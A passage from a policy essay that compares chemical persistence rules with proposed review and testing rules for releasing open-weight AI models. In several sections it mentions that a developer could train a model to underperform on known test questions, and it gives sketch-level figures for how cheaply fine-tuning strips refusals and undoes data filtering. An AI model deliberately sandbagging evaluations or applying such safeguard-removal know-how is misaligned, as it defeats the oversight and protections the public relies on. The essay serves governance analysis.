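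Dieldrin, which was used against termites and textile pests, meets every criterion. Its half-life in soil is about five years, according to Stockholm Convention material, which is ten times the treaty's threshold. A related pesticide, aldrin, rapidly turns into dieldrin. Both sets of rules count what a chemical turns into, so a manufacturer of aldrin could not avoid a review by arguing that aldrin itself soon disappears.

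The two systems would treat a less extreme chemical differently. Suppose it is toxic, with a half-life of 150 days in soil and a bioconcentration factor of 3,000. The EU would class it as PBT but not vPvB, and it would fall below the main numerical limits in Annex D. A government could still propose it under the treaty, because Annex D has alternatives to most of its numbers. It accepts evidence that a chemical is "otherwise sufficiently persistent", and high toxicity can make up for a low bioconcentration factor. The criteria for transport and harm have hardly any numbers. FAO's *Pesticide Registration Toolkit* calls them partly subjective and leaves them out of its screening tool. A chemical that meets the Annex D criteria goes on to a fuller evaluation and isn't banned at that stage.

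A substance can qualify as vPvB without proof of toxicity, but it must meet a higher threshold for persistence in soil than a PBT substance, and a threshold for build-up that is two and a half times as high. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/707* (2023), which copied these criteria into the EU's labelling law, gives much the same reasons as Cousins and colleagues for acting on persistence alone. Accumulation is hard to reverse and its long-term effects are often hard to predict, so waiting for proof of toxicity means taking the larger risk. Under REACH, both PBT and vPvB substances can become "substances of very high concern". Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, explains that authorities can require authorisation for these substances.

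### How numerical limits fail

Fixed limits make decisions faster and easier to predict. A company can commission a test before it builds a factory, and two officials with the same results should reach the same decision. The EPA had no fixed limit to apply to asbestos and spent ten years arguing that the risk was unreasonable.

The trouble starts near the line. A chemical with a soil half-life of 121 days is persistent in the EU and one with 119 days is not, although no soil test is that precise. The temperature of the test can matter more than the chemical. Breakdown slows in the cold, and regulators often convert a result from temperature T₁ to T₂ (in kelvin) with the Arrhenius equation:

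half-life at T₂ = half-life at T₁ × exp[(Eₐ/R)(1/T₂ − 1/T₁)]

Here R is the gas constant and Eₐ is the activation energy, which European regulators commonly assume to be 65.4 kilojoules per mole. At that value, cooling from 20 °C to 12 °C multiplies the half-life by about 2.1. A chemical with a half-life of 60 days in a laboratory at 20 °C would have a half-life of about 127 days in soil at 12 °C, so the temperature determines whether it exceeds the 120-day limit. Umweltbundesamt drafted criteria that specified 12 °C for soil and fresh-water sediment and 9 °C for marine sediment, but the 2023 regulation only requires data from "relevant conditions". *Proposal for a harmonised PBT identification across different regulatory frameworks* recommends standardising both the temperature and the mathematical curve that scientists fit to the decay.

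EU regulators assess doubtful cases by weighing all the evidence with expert judgement. This catches some chemicals that a single numerical threshold would miss, but it loses some of the predictability that makes a threshold attractive.

Setting a limit on the wrong property is a worse failure. In the 1990s scientists worried most about top predators such as seals and birds of prey, so they chose bioaccumulation as a criterion. Some persistent chemicals hardly build up in fish but dissolve easily and barely stick to soil, so they reach drinking water, and even advanced treatment may not remove them. Such a chemical does not meet a criterion based on bioconcentration in fish, however long it lasts.

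In 2023, more than 16 years after adopting REACH, the EU responded with new hazard classes for persistent, mobile and toxic substances (PMT) and very persistent, very mobile ones (vPvM). Mobility depends on Koc, which measures how strongly a chemical clings to organic matter in soil compared with water. A chemical with a log Koc below 3 counts as mobile, and one below 2 as very mobile. Umweltbundesamt's draft had set the mobile limit at 4, which would have included chemicals that cling up to ten times more strongly. The half-life limits are the same as for PBT and vPvB, and vPvM, like vPvB, requires no proof of toxicity. The classes require warning labels but don't ban the substances. They have applied to new substances since May 2025 and to those already on sale since November 2026, while some mixtures have until May 2028.

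### What could separate one set of weights from another

Every published model would count as persistent, so a review rule needs to test for other properties. Four are worth considering, though no legislature has adopted them as a set, and the comparisons with chemical criteria are inferences.

**Dangerous capability after modification** is the closest equivalent to toxicity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model and some without. The difference in their success rates, often called uplift, shows how much the model helps. For open weights, the testers would first remove the model's refusals and give it whatever extra training an attacker could afford.

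As with a half-life, measurement error can make it unclear whether an uplift close to the threshold is above or below it. Suppose a review starts at an uplift of 10 percentage points, and that 2 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 10 of 50 with it. The measured uplift is 16 points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 28, so the model's true uplift could be on either side of the threshold. Larger trials would narrow the interval, but they would cost more and take weeks longer.

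The answer also depends on who the imagined attacker is. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that testers define the attacker in advance, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis before they see the data. Zhang describes attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Setting this profile would be like setting the temperature for a soil test. A developer who is free to choose the attacker can test with complete beginners, who fail anyway, or with experts, who hardly need help, and report little uplift in either case. A developer can also train the model to do badly on known test questions, or make little effort to draw out its abilities.

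Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, cost less to run but become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Understanding AI puts the practical ceiling at about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A trigger at 85% would have been out of reach in 2020, and by 2025 it would have covered every leading model without distinguishing between them.

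Even good tests find danger more reliably than they rule it out. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out, despite extensive evaluation, that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Open Philanthropy, a research funder, warned that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role that safety commitments give them. These limits are a good reason to let an inconclusive result trigger a review, but a poor reason to let it block release, because hardly any capable model could then be published.

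**Durability of safeguards** can be measured by the data, computing time or money that a skilled team needs to remove them. Özcan and colleagues describe several ways to make removal harder, including training that resists tampering, encryption of the weights, and "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge. They consider all of these methods early-stage. A developer can make its safeguards look more durable than they are by testing only old or weak attacks. Durable safeguards also protect less than their difficulty for an average attacker suggests, because one successful team can post a version without them for everyone else. Durability therefore works badly as a separate criterion, and reviewers who test capability after a serious attempt at modification have already accounted for whatever protection the safeguards give.

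**The cost of running the model** is easier to measure, using the memory and hardware it needs and the price of completing a set task, such as a run through one of AISI's cyber ranges. But high cost hinders large campaigns much more than a single dangerous project, and it can fall within days of release. A model with 400 billion weights takes up about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 200 gigabytes at 4 bits, and outsiders often compress models this way. A developer could stay above a cost threshold by publishing only the full-size version, knowing that smaller ones will follow. Reviewers would therefore have to use the cost after ordinary compression.

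**The availability of substitutes** determines how much a release changes. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI found that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Zhang notes that DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, both already public, did about as well. Reviewers could make broader comparisons with the *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a statistical method that puts models on one scale even when they were evaluated on different tests. Because a general score can hide an unusual strength in biology or hacking, each field would need its own comparison.

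A developer can also easily misuse substitutes as an excuse to avoid review by choosing a flattering comparison, treating a closed model with strong monitoring as equivalent to a freely downloadable one, or pointing to its own previous release. Annex D avoids this problem because it has no criterion for alternatives, which governments consider after a chemical has passed the screen. A release rule could likewise leave marginal risk for the release decision, so that whether a model needs a review would not depend on what a rival had recently published.

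### Compute as a first screen

Uplift trials are too slow to run on every model, so most lawmakers have chosen training compute as a trigger. They count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual sums a computer does during training. For a standard language model the main training run takes roughly:

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the 10²⁵ at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk and below the 10²⁶ that California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can work out the figure before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what the model is capable of. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have followed SB 53 with similar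 frameworks, but counts which companies to cover among the choices California still has to get right.

Evidence from the first week of December 2026 weakens the case for a 10²⁶ threshold. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that set new performance records. A forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replies there that the company's largest models may still have used more, and guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less. If that guess is right, the problem extends to open weights, because AISI found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks,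 and a similarly efficient developer could match that without crossing 10²⁶.

In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish says that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs may miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵. McCandlish adds that the lower threshold may burden Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That is hard to check because other laboratories keep their figures secret.

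David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would burden smaller companies and help rich ones. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he bases this on the threshold being about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ used to train leading models. Kaplan's disclosure, which came days later, undercuts that comparison, at least for Anthropic. Sacks has a better point about the future. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes a prediction that Anthropic's draft bill, which uses 10²⁵, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second needs about 7 million hours to reach 10²⁵, which costs roughly $14 million at $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up can already pay that, and the price will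 fall.

Any fixed compute threshold will miss some capable models and catch some harmless ones. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years, a developer could reach an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations with about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss that model. Lowering the threshold would catch it, along with many harmless models whose developers trained inefficiently.

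A compute threshold is also fairly easy to game. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one (distillation) and leave the large model's compute out of the total. It can also spend heavily on experiments and synthetic training data that don't count toward any single model's total. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Yet most of its models that year fell below 10²⁶. A threshold based on a company's total spending would catch a developer like this, but would miss one that spends little and publishes a dangerous model.

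Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, seems a more direct alternative. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested it as one basis for shared limits. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) replies that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Radar Digital cautions that the companies measure loss on different data and that the test set-ups differed. The problem is worse for open weights, because outsiders can do the reinforcement learning themselves after release. Like the fish test, a limit on loss would rely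 on an accurate measurement of the wrong property.

Training compute can still serve as an initial screen, as simple laboratory tests do for chemicals. The EU accepts rough indicators, such as computer predictions of how fast a substance breaks down, as a reason to investigate further, but the Commission refused to base a hazard category on them because it would have covered too many substances. Similarly, exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP would require a developer to notify the regulator and run a short set of capability tests, and only the test results could trigger a full review. The rule would also need an equivalent of Annex D's "otherwise" clause, so that officials could call in a smaller model on good evidence. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can already designate a model below the compute threshold, and a provider above it can contest its model's classification.

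A category like vPvB would also be useful. If a model is far ahead of every published one in general ability, nobody can list in advance what people will do with it, so a full review could begin without evidence of any particular danger. A review is a weaker consequence than the EU attaches to vPvB, and it should be, because a model's great ability is also most of its value.

### Tiers of release

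A trigger can lead to options between publishing and withholding. In Özcan and colleagues' scheme for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research group, most models would remain open. A frontier model above a safety threshold but with clear scientific benefit would go only to verified researchers, who could download it much as they now get medical data from the UK Biobank. Another option is a sandbox, where people can experiment with the model without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may not fit any safe open tier.

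The middle tier, restricted download, is less secure than it looks because a single leak turns it into a public release. If each of 100 approved researchers has a 1% chance a year of leaking the file, and the leaks are independent, the annual chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With ten researchers it is under 10%. A developer can still withdraw access to a sandbox, so sandboxes belong in a different category from any download, however carefully the developer checks the recipients.

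The proposal also sets no numerical thresholds, leaving them to government safety institutes and experts in fields such as biosecurity. The compute-based laws do set numerical thresholds, but compute is a poor measure of danger. The companies' own policies fall somewhere between the two.

| Scheme | What puts a model in a higher tier | Strictest result | Main weakness for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
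| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Evaluation, reporting and security duties | No approval before release |
| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers with revenue over $500 million | Published safety framework and reports | Misses efficient models |
| Company policies | Capability thresholds that each company sets | No public release | Voluntary and inconsistent |
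| Özcan and colleagues | Failure to demonstrate safety | No open release | No thresholds yet |

Company policies work as if-then commitments. According to Zhang, a company may limit a model to verified users if it passes a lower threshold, and may keep it from the public if it passes a higher one, as happened with Mythos Preview. Nearly all the published policies set triggers for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but the thresholds differ between companies. In 2025 Anthropic flagged Opus 4 as a potentially high CBRN risk. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek soon afterwards published the weights of an updated R1, which did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been the safer model, but nobody had compared the two on a common test.

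A workable scheme would borrow the companies' if-then structure and capability thresholds, have a public body set the threshold values, and use compute only to decide who must take the tests. The values would need regular revision. REACH required the Commission to review its PBT criteria, and experts were meeting to discuss them by the autumn of 2008, little more than a year after the regulation took effect. Open releases are a few months behind the frontier, so reviewing the thresholds every six months would be closer to the right pace for model weights.

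## Testing a model that others can alter

A capability threshold needs a test, but with open weights the tested model may not be the one people end up using. Chemical regulators face a similar problem because a substance often turns into something else after it leaves the factory. They therefore test the substance as it changes.

### How chemists test for breakdown products

Under REACH, the amount of degradation testing rises with tonnage. From one tonne a year, a company normally runs a cheap screening test, mixing the substance with microbes from sewage or river water for 28 days. If the microbes break most of it down quickly, the company usually doesn't need to test degradation further. From 100 tonnes a year, a substance that fails the screen normally needs longer tests in water, soil or sediment, and the company has to identify what the substance breaks down into.

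In the standard soil test, OECD Test Guideline 307, chemists label the substance with radioactive carbon, mix it into soil and keep the soil in the dark at a constant temperature for up to 120 days. The label lets them trace the carbon into any new molecules that form. They normally identify any product that accounts for at least 10% of the radioactivity, and they also consider products below 10% that are still increasing when the test ends.

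Measuring only the original substance can be badly misleading. Suppose it has a half-life of 10 days and turns, molecule for molecule, into a product with a half-life of 1,000 days. The share of the original molecules that exist as the product after t days is:

share = [k₁/(k₁ − k₂)] × [e^(−k₂t) − e^(−k₁t)]

Here k₁ and k₂ are the loss rates of the original and the product. After 120 days, 93% of the molecules are still in the soil as the product. Only about 0.02% of the original is left, so measuring the original alone would misleadingly suggest success.

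Something like this happened with nonylphenol ethoxylates, which manufacturers used widely in industrial detergents. Bacteria in sewage works strip off most of the molecule and leave nonylphenol, which lasts longer, is more toxic to aquatic life and mimics oestrogen in fish. The EU restricted most uses in 2003. It later put the ethoxylates on REACH's authorisation list because they break down into nonylphenol.

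Someone who alters a model may be trying to make it as harmful as possible, which isn't true of the soil bacteria that alter a pollutant. Chemists can learn a lot by testing a pollutant in typical soil at a typical temperature, but a test of open weights has to include a deliberate attempt to build the most harmful version an outsider could make.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model with adversarial fine-tuning, in which testers retrain a model as an attacker would. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported doing this before release.

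*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tested gpt-oss by playing the part of an attacker. They assumed the attacker had machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without hurting its general ability. They then used reinforcement learning to make one version as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another as good as possible at hacking, using 264 practice puzzles.

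The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Practical biological knowledge, multiple choice | One point above o3 |
| Written questions on the stages of a biological attack | Above the expert baseline, but below o3 |
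| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below o3 and below the expert baseline |
| Troubleshooting 52 unpublished protocols | Below o3, but above other open models |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Below o3, with a gain from the extra training too small to be sure of |
| Simulated networks | No successes without hints, the same as o3 |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. On average the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with browsing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either field, and OpenAI published the weights.

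The budget and the use of OpenAI's own training methods make this a serious test, but Wallace and colleagues list reasons it might have missed some of what the model could do. Their training sets were small, the tools they gave the model were simple, and they did not put back the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. They also lacked the capacity to retrain the rival open models in the same way, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do and overstates what gpt-oss added.

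The result also applies only to gpt-oss, so each new frontier model needs its own test. The altered version of gpt-oss made no progress in simulated networks, but about ten months later GLM-5.2 performed roughly as well as Opus 4.5 on AISI's cyber ranges.

Other developers do less. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on a Swiss open model, describes a cheaper approach in which the developers tested each release candidate alongside a copy with the refusals removed. They also gave early access to outside evaluators, including the Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. This testing reveals what knowledge the model already contains, but not what further training could add. Z.AI published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests that SaferAI ran after the model's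 release.

### Making the dangerous version harder to build

A developer can try to slow down outsiders who want to retrain its model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a training method for this purpose and presented it as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks in its own evaluation. Casper and colleagues report that inventors of such defences often claim resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps (small updates to the weights), but that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

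*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models had been hardened against tampering, one of them with the 2024 method. The team tried 40 settings for each attack and counted only those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. It then rated compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1. Every model, hardened or not, scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. A developer who tries only one attack at its default settings can therefore easily get a reassuring result.

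Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with models of 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A keyword search flagged documents related to biological threats, and the strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the collection. A less strict version used a small classifier to put harmless documents back during the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

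The researchers tested the models with biology questions that serve as a proxy for weapons knowledge but are not dangerous. The filtered models did much worse on these than an unfiltered one and no worse on unrelated subjects. They still resisted learning the filtered material after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times what earlier methods had withstood. They also still lacked this knowledge after harmless fine-tuning, which quickly undid the other safeguards in the study.

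OpenAI had less success with a milder filter that roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that the model was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability but was trained without that reduction. Half of a large collection may be enough to learn from.

The precision of the filter matters too. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing.

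A training run of ten thousand steps on O'Brien and colleagues' model takes about 10 hours on an H200 chip and costs $50 at $5 an hour, according to Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model.

Maiwald and colleagues also trained their own models to predict the properties of proteins, some with viral proteins in the data and some without. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but had little effect on their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. The case that needed the most computation, a model with 3 billion weights, took at most 24 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H100 chip running at about a third of its top speed would take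 20 hours to do this, which would cost $79 at $4 an hour. The cost rose with the size of the model, so it might become an obstacle for much larger ones.

A newer method combines filtering with pushing the model away from the unwanted subject throughout its initial training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports that a 1-billion-weight model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up on medicine as one trained with filtering alone. If the same factor held for the 6.9-billion-weight model, which nobody has shown, the $50 attack would cost $1,000.

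These methods are worth using because they stop accidental damage and deter people with little skill or patience. But a cost of $1,000 would not stop the attacker in OpenAI's test. Filtering is also less promising for hacking than for biology, because attackers and defenders in computer security need much of the same knowledge.

### What a test before release cannot cover

OpenAI's researchers used the best methods they had in 2025, and an attacker a few years later will have better ones. A new technique can give an old model abilities that nobody could have measured at its release, as the s1 examples did for Llama 3.1. New training data can have the same effect. For instance, Wallace and colleagues had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software to train on, but somebody may later publish a large set.

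In the protein experiments, the models needed examples from a family of viruses to become good at predicting that family, and examples from other families helped little. Controls on the most dangerous biological data could therefore limit what people do with weights that are already public, at least where the data isn't public too.

Test rules can also leave out a plausible route to harm. OpenAI assumed an attacker working alone from the published weights. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's methods, notes that this excludes the case where a biology start-up extensively retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the result. An attacker could start from that version and would need far less money.

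Combinations of alterations are the hardest to anticipate. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A second safeguard blocked this, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need much help from a model. That is a fair point about single facts, but less so about a long project in which the model must combine hundreds of documents.

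Chemical testing has failed in a similar way. The fungicide tolylfluanid breaks down in soil into a substance called DMS, which seemed harmless and reached groundwater in parts of Germany. In 2006 German researchers discovered that waterworks using ozone to purify drinking water were turning DMS into NDMA, a potent carcinogen. The soil tests had correctly identified DMS, but nobody had tested it with ozone. Regulators stopped outdoor use of the fungicide the next year, but they could not stop the use of a model whose weights had already been published.

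Toxicologists allow for such gaps with a margin of safety. They commonly take the highest dose that did no harm to animals and divide it by 100, a factor of 10 for differences between animals and people and another 10 for differences among people. Tse and colleagues want a wider margin for open models than for closed ones, with evaluations triggered at lower levels of capability, but nobody yet has the data to say how wide that margin should be.

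### Fraud, concealment and outside review

All of this assumes that the tester is honest. In the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories was one of the largest toxicology laboratories in the United States, and companies used its studies to get drugs and pesticides approved. In 1976, Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the Food and Drug Administration, became suspicious of a rat study because its results looked too clean. Investigators found that staff had invented data and replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. They also found that a faulty watering system had kept one animal room very wet. Government audits later found about seven in ten of the laboratory's pesticide studies invalid, and in 1983 a jury convicted three of the laboratory's former managers.

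The FDA responded in 1978 with rules on Good Laboratory Practice. A laboratory must write a plan before a study begins and name one person responsible for the study. A quality assurance unit, separate from the staff doing the study, checks the work. The laboratory must also keep its raw data and let government inspectors examine them. The OECD adopted similar principles in 1981, and REACH requires them for new toxicity tests.

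These rules make it harder to invent a result, but a laboratory can follow all of them and still run a test that is too insensitive to find the harm. For AI, the plan would have to specify the attacker's skills, budget and data, as Zhang proposes, and the raw data would include the altered weights and complete records of the model's answers. An inspector could then check whether the testers had seriously tried to make the model dangerous. The altered weights would need strong security, since they are the dangerous version that the testers were trying to build.

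DuPont's PFAS studies, by contrast, were real, but the company concealed the results. By 1981 it had evidence that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to the baby, and within a few years it had found the chemical in drinking water near its plant in West Virginia. Section 8(e) of TSCA requires a company to tell the EPA immediately if it learns of a substantial risk from one of its chemicals. DuPont didn't report its findings, and the agency learned of them about two decades later, mainly through documents that Rob Bilott had obtained in a lawsuit.

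In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million without admitting liability. This was the EPA's largest settlement of its kind to date, but DuPont's sales that year were more than $25 billion. A duty to report has little effect if a company would pay much less for breaking it than for complying.

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* predicts that AI companies will hold back evidence in the same way. OpenAI is not known to have done so with gpt-oss, and it published far more than most developers do. But METR's outside review depended heavily on the company's goodwill. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI limited METR to recommendations that the company could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask it whether releasing the weights was wise.

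METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted 9 as adopted, while METR counted 8, including 5 of the 6 it considered most urgent. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions. However, METR removed a reference to differences between OpenAI's early draft and the published paper because OpenAI considered the draft confidential. A laboratory in a statutory review would need the right to report such differences to the regulator, regardless of who paid for the review.

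The duty to report adverse findings carries over well, because section 8(e) applies to information about a risk even if no one has been injured. The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents is narrower, since an alarming test result is not in itself an incident. A release rule could require developers to report every such result before publishing a model, including results from tests they left out of their application. The duty should continue after release, because a developer that later finds a way to draw dangerous abilities out of its model can still warn the people who would have to defend against them. These reports would often have to be confidential, since a full account could help an attacker.

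### Separating the measurement from the decision

Even when test results are honest, regulators must still decide how much risk is acceptable. American chemical regulators were struggling with this by the early 1980s. Several agencies had drawn very different estimates of risk from the same studies, because each made its own assumptions about how to extrapolate from high doses in animals to low doses in people. Congress asked for advice, and the National Research Council responded in 1983 with the Red Book.

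The report divided risk assessment into four stages. The right-hand column below is an inference about what each stage would mean for open weights.

| Stage | Question for a chemical | Question for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Can it cause harm, and of what kind? | Which harmful tasks could an altered version help with? |
| Dose-response assessment | How does harm change with the dose? | How much does the model's help raise an attacker's chance of success? |
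| Exposure assessment | Who comes into contact with it, and how much? | Who could obtain, alter and run it, and who would want to? |
| Risk characterisation | How large is the overall risk, and how uncertain? | The same |

Risk management is the separate activity of deciding what to do about the risk, and it also takes account of costs, benefits and politics. The report recommended that officials write down the assessment before choosing a policy, and that they follow published guidelines on which assumptions to make where scientific evidence is lacking. It advised against putting assessment and management in separate agencies.

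Those assumptions can decide the outcome, as the essay on forever chemicals warns: "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions". It gives the example of a May 2025 presidential order that cited no new evidence but told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its long-standing assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk. The equivalent for open weights would be to cut the imagined attacker's budget from $5 million to $5,000, which could make almost any model look safe. A regulator should therefore publish such assumptions before a particular model comes up for review.

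OpenAI partly separated measurement from decision-making, since Wallace and colleagues measured what the model could do and left the decision to others in the company. But when METR asked for clear criteria for a High rating, OpenAI described a holistic judgement. It later said that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders could therefore read the scores but couldn't tell how close the model had come to a High rating. In a public system, an independent laboratory would report the scores and their uncertainty, and the regulator would explain in writing why the remaining risk was or wasn't acceptable.

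Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, distrusted the whole approach and thought that increasingly refined measurement could become a permanent excuse for doing nothing about obvious harm. With open weights, if publication has to wait for the assessment, a regulator can block a model indefinitely by asking for more studies. If publication doesn't have to wait, a developer can release the model while experts are still arguing. A deadline such as the 60-day review limits both problems, provided that the testing plan and its assumptions are settled before it begins.

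## Allowing necessary uses and avoiding harmful substitutes

Some people may badly need a model even after a regulator has decided against allowing its weights to be published. Chemical regulators often face this problem because persistent chemicals have been used in medicines, fire extinguishers and malaria control. They usually respond with exemptions, some of which have lasted for decades. Manufacturers have also replaced banned chemicals with close relatives that cause similar problems.

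### The Montreal Protocol's essential-use test

In 1992 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted Decision IV/25, which governs when a country may keep making or importing an ozone-depleting chemical after its phase-out date. An essential use is one that society needs and that has no acceptable alternative. The decision sets a two-part test for essential uses and adds two conditions on new production. The last column below is an inference about how each part of the test and each condition would apply to a model that failed its review.

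| Requirement in Decision IV/25 | CFCs in asthma inhalers | A restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| The use is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society | Patients need a reliable dose | A hospital needs to trace an attack on its network |
| No feasible alternative is acceptable for health and the environment | New propellants needed years of development and trials | Hosted models refuse the work |
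| Users take all economically feasible steps to limit use and emissions | Factories reduce losses during filling | A few copies run on isolated machines |
| Existing stocks are not sufficient in quantity and quality | Recycled CFCs are not pure enough for medicine | No published model is good enough |

A country must nominate each use. A technical panel reviews the nomination, and the parties then approve a number of tonnes for a particular year. The parties can be strict, and in 1993 they allowed rich countries no new production of halons (fire-fighting gases) for the following year, partly because existing stocks were large enough.

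The inhaler exemption lasted much longer. Rich countries stopped making CFCs for most purposes at the end of 1995, but the parties renewed exemptions for inhalers into the mid-2010s. The quantities shrank as companies brought out CFC-free versions, and the last CFC inhalers left the US market at the end of 2013.

The parties wrote a looser test for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil. A use qualifies as "critical" if losing the chemical would cause significant market disruption and no feasible alternative exists. For 2005, the first year of the ban in rich countries, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its 1991 consumption, although American companies already had thousands of tonnes stored. It obtained exemptions every year until 2016, when the amount was down to about 235 tonnes. The system did eventually work, but growers could meet a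 test based on market disruption far more easily than one based on health or safety. An exemption for model weights based on commercial need would have the same weakness, since almost any company could say that a better model would help its business.

### Expiry dates and DDT

Under the Stockholm Convention, a country can register for a "specific exemption", which normally expires five years after the listing of the chemical takes effect. A country that wants more time has to ask the parties, who can extend the exemption by up to five years. Once no country is registered for an exemption, no country can register for it again. A permanent exemption, by contrast, continues until enough parties vote to end it.

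Some exemptions are much weaker than this. The parties allowed countries to recycle plastics containing certain brominated flame retardants until 2030, and campaigners have since found those chemicals in children's toys. Brazil has kept using sulfluramid, an ant poison that breaks down into the banned chemical PFOS, under an "acceptable purpose" exemption, which does not expire automatically.

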